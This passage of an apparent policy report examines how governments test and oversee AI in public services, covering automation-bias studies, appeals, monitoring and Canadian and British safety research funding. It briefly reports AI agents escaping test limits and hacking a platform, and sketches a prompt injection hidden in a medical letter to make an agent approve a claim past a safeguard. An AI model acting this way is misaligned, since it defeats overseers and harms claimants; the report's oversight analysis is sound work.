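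Relins and Birks think the usual remedies are inadequate. Expert evaluators have no agreed standard for this work, and an officer who checks a long summary properly has to repeat much of the reading. Limiting strict checks to high-stakes uses doesn't solve the problem either, because a summary written for filing may later help a supervisor decide whether to act on a threat to a child.

They make four recommendations, each building on the one before:

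1. Official rules should distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI, and count any system as general-purpose if such a model performs part of the work.
2. Police should use a narrow tool where one is feasible, and record why when it isn't.
3. Operational use of general-purpose models should stop until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks and gathered enough results.
4. An independent regulator should produce that evidence, publish its methods, decide when use can begin and suspend approval when a model changes.

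Relins and Birks base their case on research about language models in general. They cite a study by Rein in which AI-written code that had passed automated tests was often unfit for use. Another study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, involved nearly 77,000 people and found that methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Relins and Birks add no measurements from police forces, so they show why harm is plausible but not how common it is.

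Relins and Birks also overstate how hard it is to test open-ended text. The Home Office specialists identified faulty summaries, and the Colorado reviewers compared questionnaires blind. Both methods were imperfect, but each measured something useful about one task. Classifying systems by their underlying model is also too broad, because if a general-purpose model only copies a date of birth from a form, testers can check whether it is right and calculate an error rate. Narrow tools have also done a lot of damage, as the Dutch childcare scandal showed. Relins and Birks accept that a measurable system is not necessarily safe.

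The most serious objection to testing a system before wide use is that delay also harms people. Magesh and colleagues note that, as of 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for their disability appeals to be resolved, and an estimated 7% died before then. During the pandemic, the share of US unemployment claims paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. In Britain, asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to EIN, an immigration news service. Relins and Birks themselves say that the possible benefits for police are real.

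These costs are a good reason to test quickly. They justify skipping tests only if the tool is already likely to shorten the wait, but the Colorado tool saved only four seconds. The Home Office tools help with first decisions, so they would not directly shorten the wait for an appeal. Bad summaries could lengthen the appeal queue if they led to wrong refusals.

During a pause on operational use, agencies can still test a system on past cases and in silent runs, which put nobody at risk. For child protection summaries, it seems reasonable to require those tests before officers rely on the output. A blanket pause is harder to defend for a tool that drafts press releases, since an officer can easily check the draft and a mistake would do little harm.

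### What an evaluation report should disclose

People outside the department can judge a test only if they know how it worked. In the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, the institute recommends openness by default, with more detail for systems that could do more harm. It asks evaluators to report:

- what question the test was meant to answer, and for which users and setting
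- what they measured and how, including the type of test data, the scoring rules and any human checks on automated marking
- which version of the model or system they tested, with its settings and instructions
- how uncertain the results are, and where they may not apply
- any relationship with the developer or the organisation using the system

The institute illustrates uncertainty with a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. Its score on other questions of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. If a rival model gets 87, the two ranges overlap, and the test may give a department no good reason to prefer the rival.

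Most of the British evaluations would need only small additions to meet this standard. The Home Office disclosed its sample sizes and the faulty summaries. The Government Digital Service described its research methods in detail, but gave its 90% accuracy score without a range. It also said that GOV.UK Chat beats popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but did not give the assistants' scores. Both organisations were evaluating tools they wanted to use, which is a conflict of interest even if everyone was honest.

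The institute advises evaluators to withhold dangerous technical information and attack methods that would help someone misuse a system. They should also keep a large part of their test questions private, so that developers can't train later models on them. The benefits office could publish its marking rules and a few invented claims, give the full results to an independent reviewer, and keep the real claims for testing the next version. This would also protect the claimants' medical records.

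## Human review, appeals and monitoring once a system is in use

Suppose the benefits office finishes its trials and caseworkers across the country start using the model's summaries of medical evidence to decide disability claims. The office will then learn of a bad summary only if a caseworker notices it, the claimant challenges the decision, or somebody checks finished cases.

Governments rely mostly on caseworkers to review AI output. A minister told MPs that the British government's AI Playbook, a guide for departments, emphasises human validation of high-risk decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest levels. But human review offers no protection if the caseworker approves every summary without opening the file.

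### What a reviewer needs

To catch a missing diagnosis, the caseworker has to see the original medical letters and have time to read them. Suppose a caseworker has 360 minutes a day for claims and needs 30 minutes to read a file properly and compare it with the summary. If there are more cases than that allows, the share the caseworker can check is:

360 ÷ (cases per day × 30)

The table assumes that 9% of summaries are faulty, the share that specialists removed in the Home Office's asylum pilot. It also assumes, generously, that a caseworker who reads the whole file finds every fault.

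| Cases per day | Minutes per case | Share checked in full | Faulty summaries missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 18 | 60% | 0.7 |
| 40 | 9 | 30% | 2.5 |
| 80 | 4.5 | 15% | 6.1 |

A caseworker who handles 40 cases a day misses about 550 faulty summaries in a 220-day working year. If the office bought the tool to raise output from 12 cases a day to 40, it has given up most of its human review, even though its written procedure still requires a person to check every claim.

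Staff also need to know where the tool tends to go wrong. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare work, warns that restrictive contracts can make it hard for staff to get information about a model, and that staff may come to rely on the model too much.

A caseworker who finds a fault needs the authority to act on it. *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, published by theHRDIRECTOR, describes a lab experiment in which managers paid bonuses to people who could either follow an AI recommendation or use their own judgement. The managers wanted them to follow the AI even when its advice was worse. The experiment was not about civil servants, but a benefits office could create the same pressure by counting how often each caseworker overrules the software.

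Caseworkers need to hear about their mistakes. If a tribunal overturns a refusal and nobody tells the caseworker who made it, they will probably read the next summary in the same way. Making staff tick a box to confirm a check, as Ontario may do for doctors who use AI notes, does not give them this feedback.

### Do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Much of the older evidence on it came from people with little stake in the task, such as online workers judging whether a criminal would reoffend. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field. When other studies of experts working in their own field did find the bias, it was much weaker.

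*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment for a benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a suggested answer with each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

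Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right. Those with the best chatbots, which were 96% to 100% accurate, scored 27 percentage points higher. Even the worst chatbots, at 53% to 73%, added eight points. But individual wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, the results were:

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
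|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These figures give a rough idea of when suggestions are worth showing. On hard questions, a correct suggestion adds about 45 points and a wrong one subtracts about 9, so suggestions help on balance if more than about 17% of them are right. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one subtracts about 45, so more than about 81% must be right for suggestions to help. The second threshold is very uncertain because there were only four easy questions. Still, an office might do better to hide suggestions on matters its staff already know well.

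Current models are not far above that threshold, if they reach it at all. The top score on the food stamp questions in Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* is 77%, by Claude Opus 5. The two sets of questions differ, and a model probably scores above its average on easy questions.

The caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They also ignored a lot of correct advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%.

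Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other tools, so the experiment tested reviewers who had no independent information. A caseworker with the policy manual open might catch more wrong answers, but checking takes time. In the experiment, the median caseworker spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds on one without.

Other experiments have found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

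The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were similarly unlikely to change their judgements. They assessed whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake 29 times. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

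The low rates may partly reflect the design of both studies, which counted only people who changed an answer they had already given. The Los Angeles caseworkers, by contrast, saw the suggestion together with the question. People may find it easier to resist bad advice after forming a view. The benefits office could test this by asking caseworkers to read some files and record their own view before opening the summary, though the office would lose the time the summary saves on those cases.

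Reviewers who defer less to an AI don't necessarily make better decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a fair AI and others from a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, and tended to accept suggestions that matched their own leanings. EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. A department therefore can't rely on reviewers to correct a biased model.

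The way a tool presents its advice can also affect whether people catch its errors. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers accepted more than half of the incorrect answers on relatively clear questions, and 90% of them when the chatbot was presented as a friend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took extra effort. An office will probably get fewer corrections if approving a summary takes one click but correcting it means filling in a form.

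### Checking the work of an agent

An agent gives a reviewer more to check, because a mistake can occur at any step and the final result may still look complete. There is little direct evidence about agents in public offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on human oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people working with an agent that wrote code. Each person had six tasks, and the agent's code had a hidden fault in two of them. The automated checks passed the faulty code, but the researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions.

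Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. For a benefits office, this suggests putting people who know the benefit rules well in charge of checking an agent, even if they have never used one.

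Feedback may help people fix more faults, but perhaps not for long. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. In tasks that came straight after an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed only one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

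A clearer display doesn't necessarily help people judge an AI agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Many of those who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

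An office that uses an agent to close cases should therefore check some results from scratch. If the agent has calculated a payment, a second caseworker can work it out from the original documents without seeing the agent's steps.

### Appeals and the errors they miss

Claimants can catch mistakes that caseworkers miss, because they know their own lives. A woman who has had seizures can tell without a medical file that a summary is wrong when it says she has "no history of seizures". An appeal also gives her case to someone who isn't trying to clear that day's queue.

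Successful appeals are a poor measure of how many mistakes an office makes, though:

errors found = wrong decisions × share who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose the office wrongly refuses 5,000 claimants. If a tenth of them appeal and 80% of those win, appeals reveal 400 errors, or 8% of the total. The missing cases also distort comparisons between groups. If 20% of wrongly refused claimants with an adviser appeal, but only 2% of those without one, errors will look ten times as common among people with advisers, even if both groups have the same number of wrongful refusals.

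Many people don't appeal because they don't know that software affected their case. Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the British government informs people about the use of their data in AI mainly through a set of records on GOV.UK, according to Parallel Parliament. Few claimants will search a government website for a record of a tool they have never heard of. Those who do may still struggle to challenge the tool's output. Salahuddin and colleagues argue that existing appeals processes were not built to deal with algorithmic reasoning.

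Some errors never lead to an appeal. Nobody appeals when the office approves a claim by mistake. A man who doesn't apply because a chatbot wrongly told him he wasn't eligible has no decision to challenge, and the office has no record of him.

The office can reduce the gap by sending the AI summary with the decision letter, so the claimant can check it. It should record whether the summary contributed to each successful appeal, and have experts review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. When several appeals expose the same fault, the office should reopen similar cases without waiting for more complaints. Michigan's review of its automatic fraud findings shows how many wrong decisions those cases can include.

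### What to monitor and when to stop

To investigate a mistake, the office needs a log of the model version, instructions and documents used to produce the summary, the summary itself, the caseworker's changes and the result of any appeal. If the system is an agent, the office also needs a record of every step the agent took and any data it opened. These logs contain medical details, so the office has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

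The log should also record staff behaviour, including how often staff use the system. If caseworkers stop opening the medical letters, human review is failing even if the model is no worse. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* covers a 14-week pilot of a benefits chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which use tended to decline over time. A department would want to know whether caseworkers were using it less because they had learned the rules or because they no longer trusted the answers.

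Some changes should lead to a new test or a new restriction straight away:

| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Rerun the office's own test cases, before release if possible |
| The benefit's rules change | Test the claims that the new rule affects |
| Staff start using summaries for another benefit | Repeat the impact assessment |
| Reviewers leave or the caseload rises | Work out again how many files staff can check |
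| Several appeals reveal the same omission | Limit or suspend the tool and review similar claims |

Some faults develop without any obvious change, so the office also needs regular spot checks, and small samples can easily miss a problem. Suppose 2% of summaries usually contain a serious fault and a bad update doubles the rate to 4%. If experts check 50 random summaries a week and investigate when they find four or more faults, they have about a 14% chance of noticing the change in any one week. With 500 checks a week and a threshold of 17 faults, the chance is about 78%. Both thresholds produce false alarms in about 2% to 3% of normal weeks.

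This makes cuts to checking harmful. If Open Rights Group is right that experts checked only 0.3% of the Home Office's asylum summaries this spring and summer, the department would have had to produce about 167,000 summaries a week for experts to check 500 of them.

The office should decide before launch which results will make it suspend the tool, and who can suspend it without the minister's permission. A single summary that could lead to a death may justify stopping at once. A slow rise in minor omissions may justify limiting the tool to simpler claims while staff investigate. Amsterdam stopped its fraud model after a three-month pilot, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew four AI uses at the federal deadline.

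People outside the office usually need to hear about an incident as well. Affected claimants need to know so they can ask for a new decision. The vendor may be able to fix the fault, and other departments using the same model may have it too.

The British government is still working out its arrangements for major incidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from the committee chair Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The team could help if an agent breaks into a government system, but a benefits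 summariser leaving a diagnosis out of a few hundred files would probably not count as a major incident.

### What Britain's public records leave out

The records that Baroness Lloyd mentioned follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for describing a public body's algorithmic tools. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), all government departments must publish these records, as must other national public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public.

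The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. When asked in February 2026 whether the government had a register of AI systems, the minister Ian Murray said that more records were being added regularly as part of a phased rollout, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Readers can use the records to find out what a tool does, but during a phased rollout a missing record doesn't show that a department has no such tool. An assistant that staff use for internal drafting may fall outside the standard, even though its text can later influence a decision.

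They also do not provide a central list of the models that departments use, which Britain still lacks. An MP who wants to know has to ask each department separately. In November 2026, Ben Spencer asked whether the Department for Work and Pensions used any open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from a Chinese developer. The department replied that it did not (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

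Other public bodies also have incomplete records. The Scottish Government, asked for details of its AI use, said the information was spread across departments, with no central system, and would cost too much to collect. The Ministry of Defence doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI tools produce (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

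Departments might spend months listing every spelling checker in a very detailed register, and a public list of defence models could help an attacker. A private central record of each model, its version and the services that depend on it would avoid most of these problems. The public could still read about the tools that affect them under the existing standard.

### Who should hold a department to account?

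A department's own staff can act fastest because they have the logs and the authority to stop the system, and they know which claims are urgent. This makes internal monitoring most useful for catching faults early. But staff may have promoted the tool, and their minister may have promised savings from it, so their monitoring is least reliable when an honest result would be embarrassing.

Outside auditors have less reason to protect the project. They can also compare organisations, as the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) did in a survey of British public bodies. Of those that replied, 37% had deployed AI, but only 21% had an AI strategy, and 70% said a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting it. However, audits can come late, and auditors lack the power to enforce their recommendations. New York's auditors tested the MyCity chatbot almost two years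 after its launch, and the office responsible rejected all seven of their recommendations.

Unlike the other two, legal liability can make the state pay the people it has harmed, which also gives departments a financial reason to prevent harm. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues for enforceable accountability that covers an agency's own AI as well as its vendors'. The Robodebt settlements show that this can work, but the victims waited years, and people who never learn that they were wronged can't sue.

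A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the United States, a court let a claim proceed against Workday on the theory that the software company had acted as an employer's agent when it screened job applicants. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) discuss both cases in *Law at the Speed of AI* and argue that an organisation can be liable even if it didn't foresee exactly what its AI agent would do, as long as the kind of harm was foreseeable.

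Blycha and colleagues think existing law will still struggle with agents, especially when agents from several organisations act together and nobody can show who authorised what. It remains unsettled whether organisations should face strict liability, which would make them liable for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care. Strict liability would spare claimants from proving what went wrong inside the software, but Blycha and colleagues warn that organisations with no practical way to manage or insure the risk might avoid agents altogether. They propose a legal registry and control system of their own design, so they have an interest in presenting the gap in the law as large. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued a legal statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026, and Taylor (2026), in *Taylor Tabled 2025-2026*, asked the government for its assessment.

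It makes sense for a benefits office to use all three: staff who monitor the tool every week, auditors who can inspect the logs without notice, and courts for claimants the office refuses to compensate. Auditors and courts depend on the office's records. If the office doesn't keep the summary a caseworker read, a claimant may never be able to prove that the model left out her diagnosis.

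## How government research programmes on AI safety work

Governments also fund research on AI safety because most departments would struggle to solve some of the problems with their own staff. For example, a benefits office that keeps perfect logs may still not know how to stop a language model from leaving a diagnosis out of a medical summary.

In Canada, the question could get funding in two ways. A university researcher could propose it to CIFAR, which distributes grants for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Or the government could decide it wants an answer and have the National Research Council (NRC) work on it.

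### Who chooses the questions in Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is based in the federal industry department, where a small office oversees the research agenda. Other organisations do most of the research. CIFAR received C$27 million of the institute's original C$50 million (CIFAR, 2024). The other C$23 million has to pay for everything else over five years, including the National Research Council's projects.

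The government calls CIFAR's work "investigator-led" because researchers write the proposals, but their choice of topics is limited because CIFAR agreed to support priorities that the institute identifies. A research council meets monthly to advise CIFAR. Its members come from CIFAR, the NRC and Canada's three national AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. All ten of CIFAR's first grants went to teams with at least one member from those three institutes. This is hard to avoid because much of Canada's AI expertise is there, but it means that a fairly small community both advises on the programme and receives its money.

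The programme used the International AI Safety Report to guide its choice of first topics, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. That report is about general-purpose AI, so a proposal to study chatbots or agents fits the programme better than one to study fraud scores, even though fraud scores have done more documented harm to claimants.

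The NRC's projects are meant to serve the government's own priorities on AI safety. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute describes these projects on its website but doesn't explain how a department could propose a problem. An official at the benefits office who wanted help with missing diagnoses would not learn there whom to ask.

### What CIFAR has paid for

CIFAR began with ten Catalyst Grants (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*), then set up two larger Solution Networks (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). Four more projects came through the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems to their intended goals (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The latest eight projects draw on the social sciences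 and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

| Award | Announced | Projects | Money for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, perhaps extended to two |
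| Catalyst Projects | March 2026 | 8 | Just over C$1 million between them |

These 24 awards add up to a little over C$4 million before any extensions, or about 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million.

A Catalyst Grant supports up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year. That is enough to develop a method and try it on public data or volunteers, but probably not to run a trial like the one in Colorado's unemployment agency, which required the agency's cooperation, past claims and staff time. None of CIFAR's project descriptions mentions access to a department's case files. Several teams plan to recruit members of the public for experiments, and one will generate its own data from simulated physics.

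According to the descriptions, one network focuses on the courts, one project is about AI in public consultations, and another is about AI that expresses empathy in health care. None of the 24 is specifically about decisions on benefits, tax or immigration, and none is about software that scores people for fraud.

CIFAR's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) highlights three pieces of work from the first year. In one project, researchers are building a tool to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns. A team at Mila, the Montreal institute, is developing protections for users of companion chatbots. The Vector Institute in Toronto compared the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

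### Fake evidence in court

Forging a video for a court case used to take a lot of time and money, but AI has made it cheap. People also file court documents written by language models, which can contain invented facts. The courts network, led by Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, is trying to build a free, open-source tool that can spot both.

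Existing general-purpose detection tools are not precise enough for courts and don't fit legal procedures, according to CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*. The team plans to design its tool with judicial officers and lawyers. Grossman also wants the tool to indicate when its results are uncertain and to be simple enough for people who represent themselves.

An invented example shows why an "unsure" verdict is useful. Suppose a court receives 1,000 videos and 20 are fake:

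| Verdict | Fake videos | Genuine videos |
|---|---|---|
| Probably fake | 10 | 5 |
| Unsure | 8 | 92 |
| Probably genuine | 2 | 883 |

If the tool had to give a firm verdict on the 100 unsure videos, calling them all fake would cast doubt on 92 genuine exhibits, while calling them all genuine would let eight more forgeries through. The third verdict, "unsure", allows experts to concentrate on those 100 videos and the 15 that the tool considers fake.

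When the tool can't decide, somebody has to pay for an expert. People without a lawyer, whom the network particularly wants to help, may be unable to afford that.

The team argues that a tool that gets only 50% to 70% of the way would still be a big help. That seems right if a judge treats the tool's verdict as a reason to look more closely. Treating it as proof would be dangerous, because a third of the videos marked "probably fake" in the example are genuine. The experiments with caseworkers suggest that some people would make that mistake. CIFAR's page on the network has no test results so far.

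### Software that misreads a dialect

More than 140 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin English, mostly in West Africa. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify it as offensive, which can lead to censorship on social media and discrimination in services. The second network, led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University, plans to create the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin, along with open-source tools to reduce the bias. Canada's International Development Research Centre is paying part of the cost.

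One way to measure this kind of bias is to write the same message in standard English and in Pidgin, such as "I am annoyed because you have not paid me" and "I dey vex because una never pay me". Testers run many such pairs through a model. If the model flags 20 of 1,000 standard English messages as abusive and 120 of the 1,000 Pidgin ones, the difference must come from the language, since each pair means the same thing. This works only if the translations are good. A group of citizens in Nigeria will help the network evaluate both the data and the models.

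Ogbuokiri hopes the work will also benefit immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who use other varieties of English. A Canadian department could write its own pairs, so the method should transfer well. But the scores for Pidgin won't apply to other dialects, because a model that handles Pidgin fairly could still misread them. Brooks has so far described plans for the network but no measurements.

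### Rules for agents

Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto received a Catalyst Grant to make AI agents follow an organisation's rules. She aims to write the desired behaviour in a form that software can check and people can read. For example, a system might extract formal rules from a training manual.

In November 2026, a paper on a closely related subject acknowledged a Catalyst Grant: *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026). Runtime verification means checking a program while it runs, in addition to testing it beforehand. An agent in the benefits office shows how this could work:

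1. The staff manual requires a claimant's consent before anyone looks at their tax records.
2. The office turns this into a rule about the order of events: "open tax record" may happen only after "consent recorded".
3. A separate program, called a monitor, watches every action the agent tries to take.
4. If the agent tries to open a tax record without recorded consent, the monitor blocks it or alerts a caseworker.

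This directly addresses the risk that an agent will use data a caseworker has no right to see. The monitor doesn't need to determine why the agent requested the record.

Other rules are harder to check. "Don't pressure the claimant" has no simple event to look for, so a language model may have to judge whether the agent broke it. That model will sometimes be wrong, and the mistakes add up:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)^(steps × rules)

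Here *f* is the chance that a single check raises a false alarm, and the formula assumes the checks are independent. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to close a case and the monitor checks ten rules at each step, which makes 200 checks. About 18% of cases will have at least one false alarm if *f* is 0.1%, and about 87% will if *f* is 1%. Caseworkers who get that many false alarms will soon start dismissing alarms, so the office might do better with a few rules that software can check exactly.

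The acknowledgements in *Runtime Verification* also show how mixed research funding is. Besides CIFAR, the researchers received money from Canada's main science funding council and from the Communications Security Establishment, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Ontario, the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors and a company that provided computing also supported the work. Crediting a paper like this to the safety institute alone would be misleading.

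### Failures too rare to see

A department that tests 3,000 cases and finds no failures still can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is working on this problem with funding from the Alignment Project. She plans to apply established statistical methods for rare events, which language model testers seldom use. Brooks doesn't say which methods, but one well-known example is splitting.

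Take an applicant who hides an instruction in a medical letter, telling the agent to approve the claim. For the trick to work, suppose three things have to happen. The agent must treat the hidden line as an instruction, then open the claim for editing, then mark it as verified despite a safeguard. If each happens once in 100 attempts, the whole failure happens once in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

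Testers who ran the agent 30,000 times from the beginning would have about a 97% chance of seeing no failure. With splitting, they run it 10,000 times, and in about 100 of those runs the agent accepts the hidden instruction. They save those runs at that point and restart from them 10,000 times to estimate how often the agent goes on to open the claim. They do the same for the last step. The total is still 30,000 runs, but the testers have an estimate for each step and can multiply them to estimate the overall chance of failure.

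However, they have to know the route to the failure. If the agent can approve a claim without opening it for editing, the estimate will leave out failures that happen that way. Splitting is therefore more useful for dangers a department has already identified than for unexpected ones. Jiang's project may find a better approach, but it received funding only in February 2026, initially for one year.

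### When a caring tone gets in the way

One of the new Catalyst Projects is relevant to health, the Canadian government's first AI mission. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, will test whether a language model that sounds sympathetic makes people trust its medical advice too much. He plans large experiments to isolate the features responsible, and will analyse the results with signal detection theory.

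This theory separates two things that a simple accuracy score combines: how well people can tell good advice from bad, and how willing they are to accept any advice at all. Suppose people accept 80% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice from a chatbot with a neutral tone, but 90% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice when it sounds warm.

The usual measure of how well people tell them apart is *d′*, where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

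*d′* = *z*(correct advice accepted) − *z*(wrong advice accepted)

For the neutral chatbot, *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. For the warm one, it is 1.28 − 0, or 1.28. In this invented case, the warm tone has made people more accepting and also worse at spotting bad advice. A warning might correct the problem if people had only become more accepting, but if they also find it harder to tell good advice from bad, a hospital would do better to change the chatbot's tone.

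Inzlicht's concern is plausible because community health workers often accepted wrong answers from a chatbot presented as a friend. The project also aims to design "circuit breakers" for regulators, but by Davidson's account the experiments have not yet been run.

### The National Research Council's projects and laboratory

Much less is public about the research the government directs itself. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament, reports 13 projects. The note is dated September 2025 but mentions events from that November, so the count is probably from late 2025 or later.

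The briefing lists four example topics: detecting deepfakes, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. It doesn't include project titles, budgets, methods or results. The robotics work fits one of the government's priority sectors, and deepfake detection could help a department that checks people's identity online. But outsiders can't tell from these topics whether any project examines a system that a department uses.

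Some of the secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of how to fool a deepfake detector would help criminals. That argument doesn't apply to a project's title or budget. CIFAR publishes both, at least for its grants and networks, even though the sums are much smaller.

The institute's joint work with other countries is better documented. It helped publish results from joint tests of AI models in February 2025 and a research agenda on AI-generated content that July. It has also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to tests of how models perform in different languages. Many Canadians speak these languages at home, so a model that gave worse answers in Farsi could leave some of them with worse public services. The institute also has an agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere on safety research and testing. This could be useful to departments that buy from Cohere if they get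 to see the results.

The NRC is also setting up an AI Safety Lab with the institute's money. It outlined its plans in a job advertisement for the lab's head, *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, which closed on 8 June 2026. The new head will build a team, run large-scale tests on frontier models and develop standard test procedures that others can repeat. Candidates should know two model-testing tools, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. Shared tools make it easier for other countries to check the lab's results.

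Most of the duties concern frontier models, but the job also involves turning results into tools and advice for people across government. The lab could therefore help the benefits office even without testing its service, for example by publishing a procedure for measuring omissions in summaries that the office could run on its own past claims.

The national AI strategy of June 2026 added C$50 million for the institute, doubling its announced funding. The Government of Canada wants the institute to track new risks, do more technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models. The government set aside none of the money for testing departments' own systems.

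According to Public Policy Forum's *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*, the institute's original budget of C$50 million is only about 2% of the whole package. That share is a rough guide at best, because a supercomputer costs far more than a team of testers. Comparing the budget with other safety spending is more informative. In September, the government put C$150 million into LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build a new kind of AI model, and Germany added €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). Canada's contribution alone is three times the institute's original budget.

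LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also received one of the C$100,000 Catalyst Grants, for a project that aims to build a guardrail that monitors AI agents. If either effort succeeds, departments could benefit from safer products without doing their own research. Canada has announced far less money for research on errors that come from a department's own rules, data or staffing.

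### Britain's grants for safer systems

The UK's AI Security Institute has run a scheme aimed much more directly at AI in use. The scheme opened in October 2024, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* lists £4 million for the first phase, out of a total fund of £8.5 million. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented the scheme as a way to build public trust while the government sped up the adoption of AI in public services.

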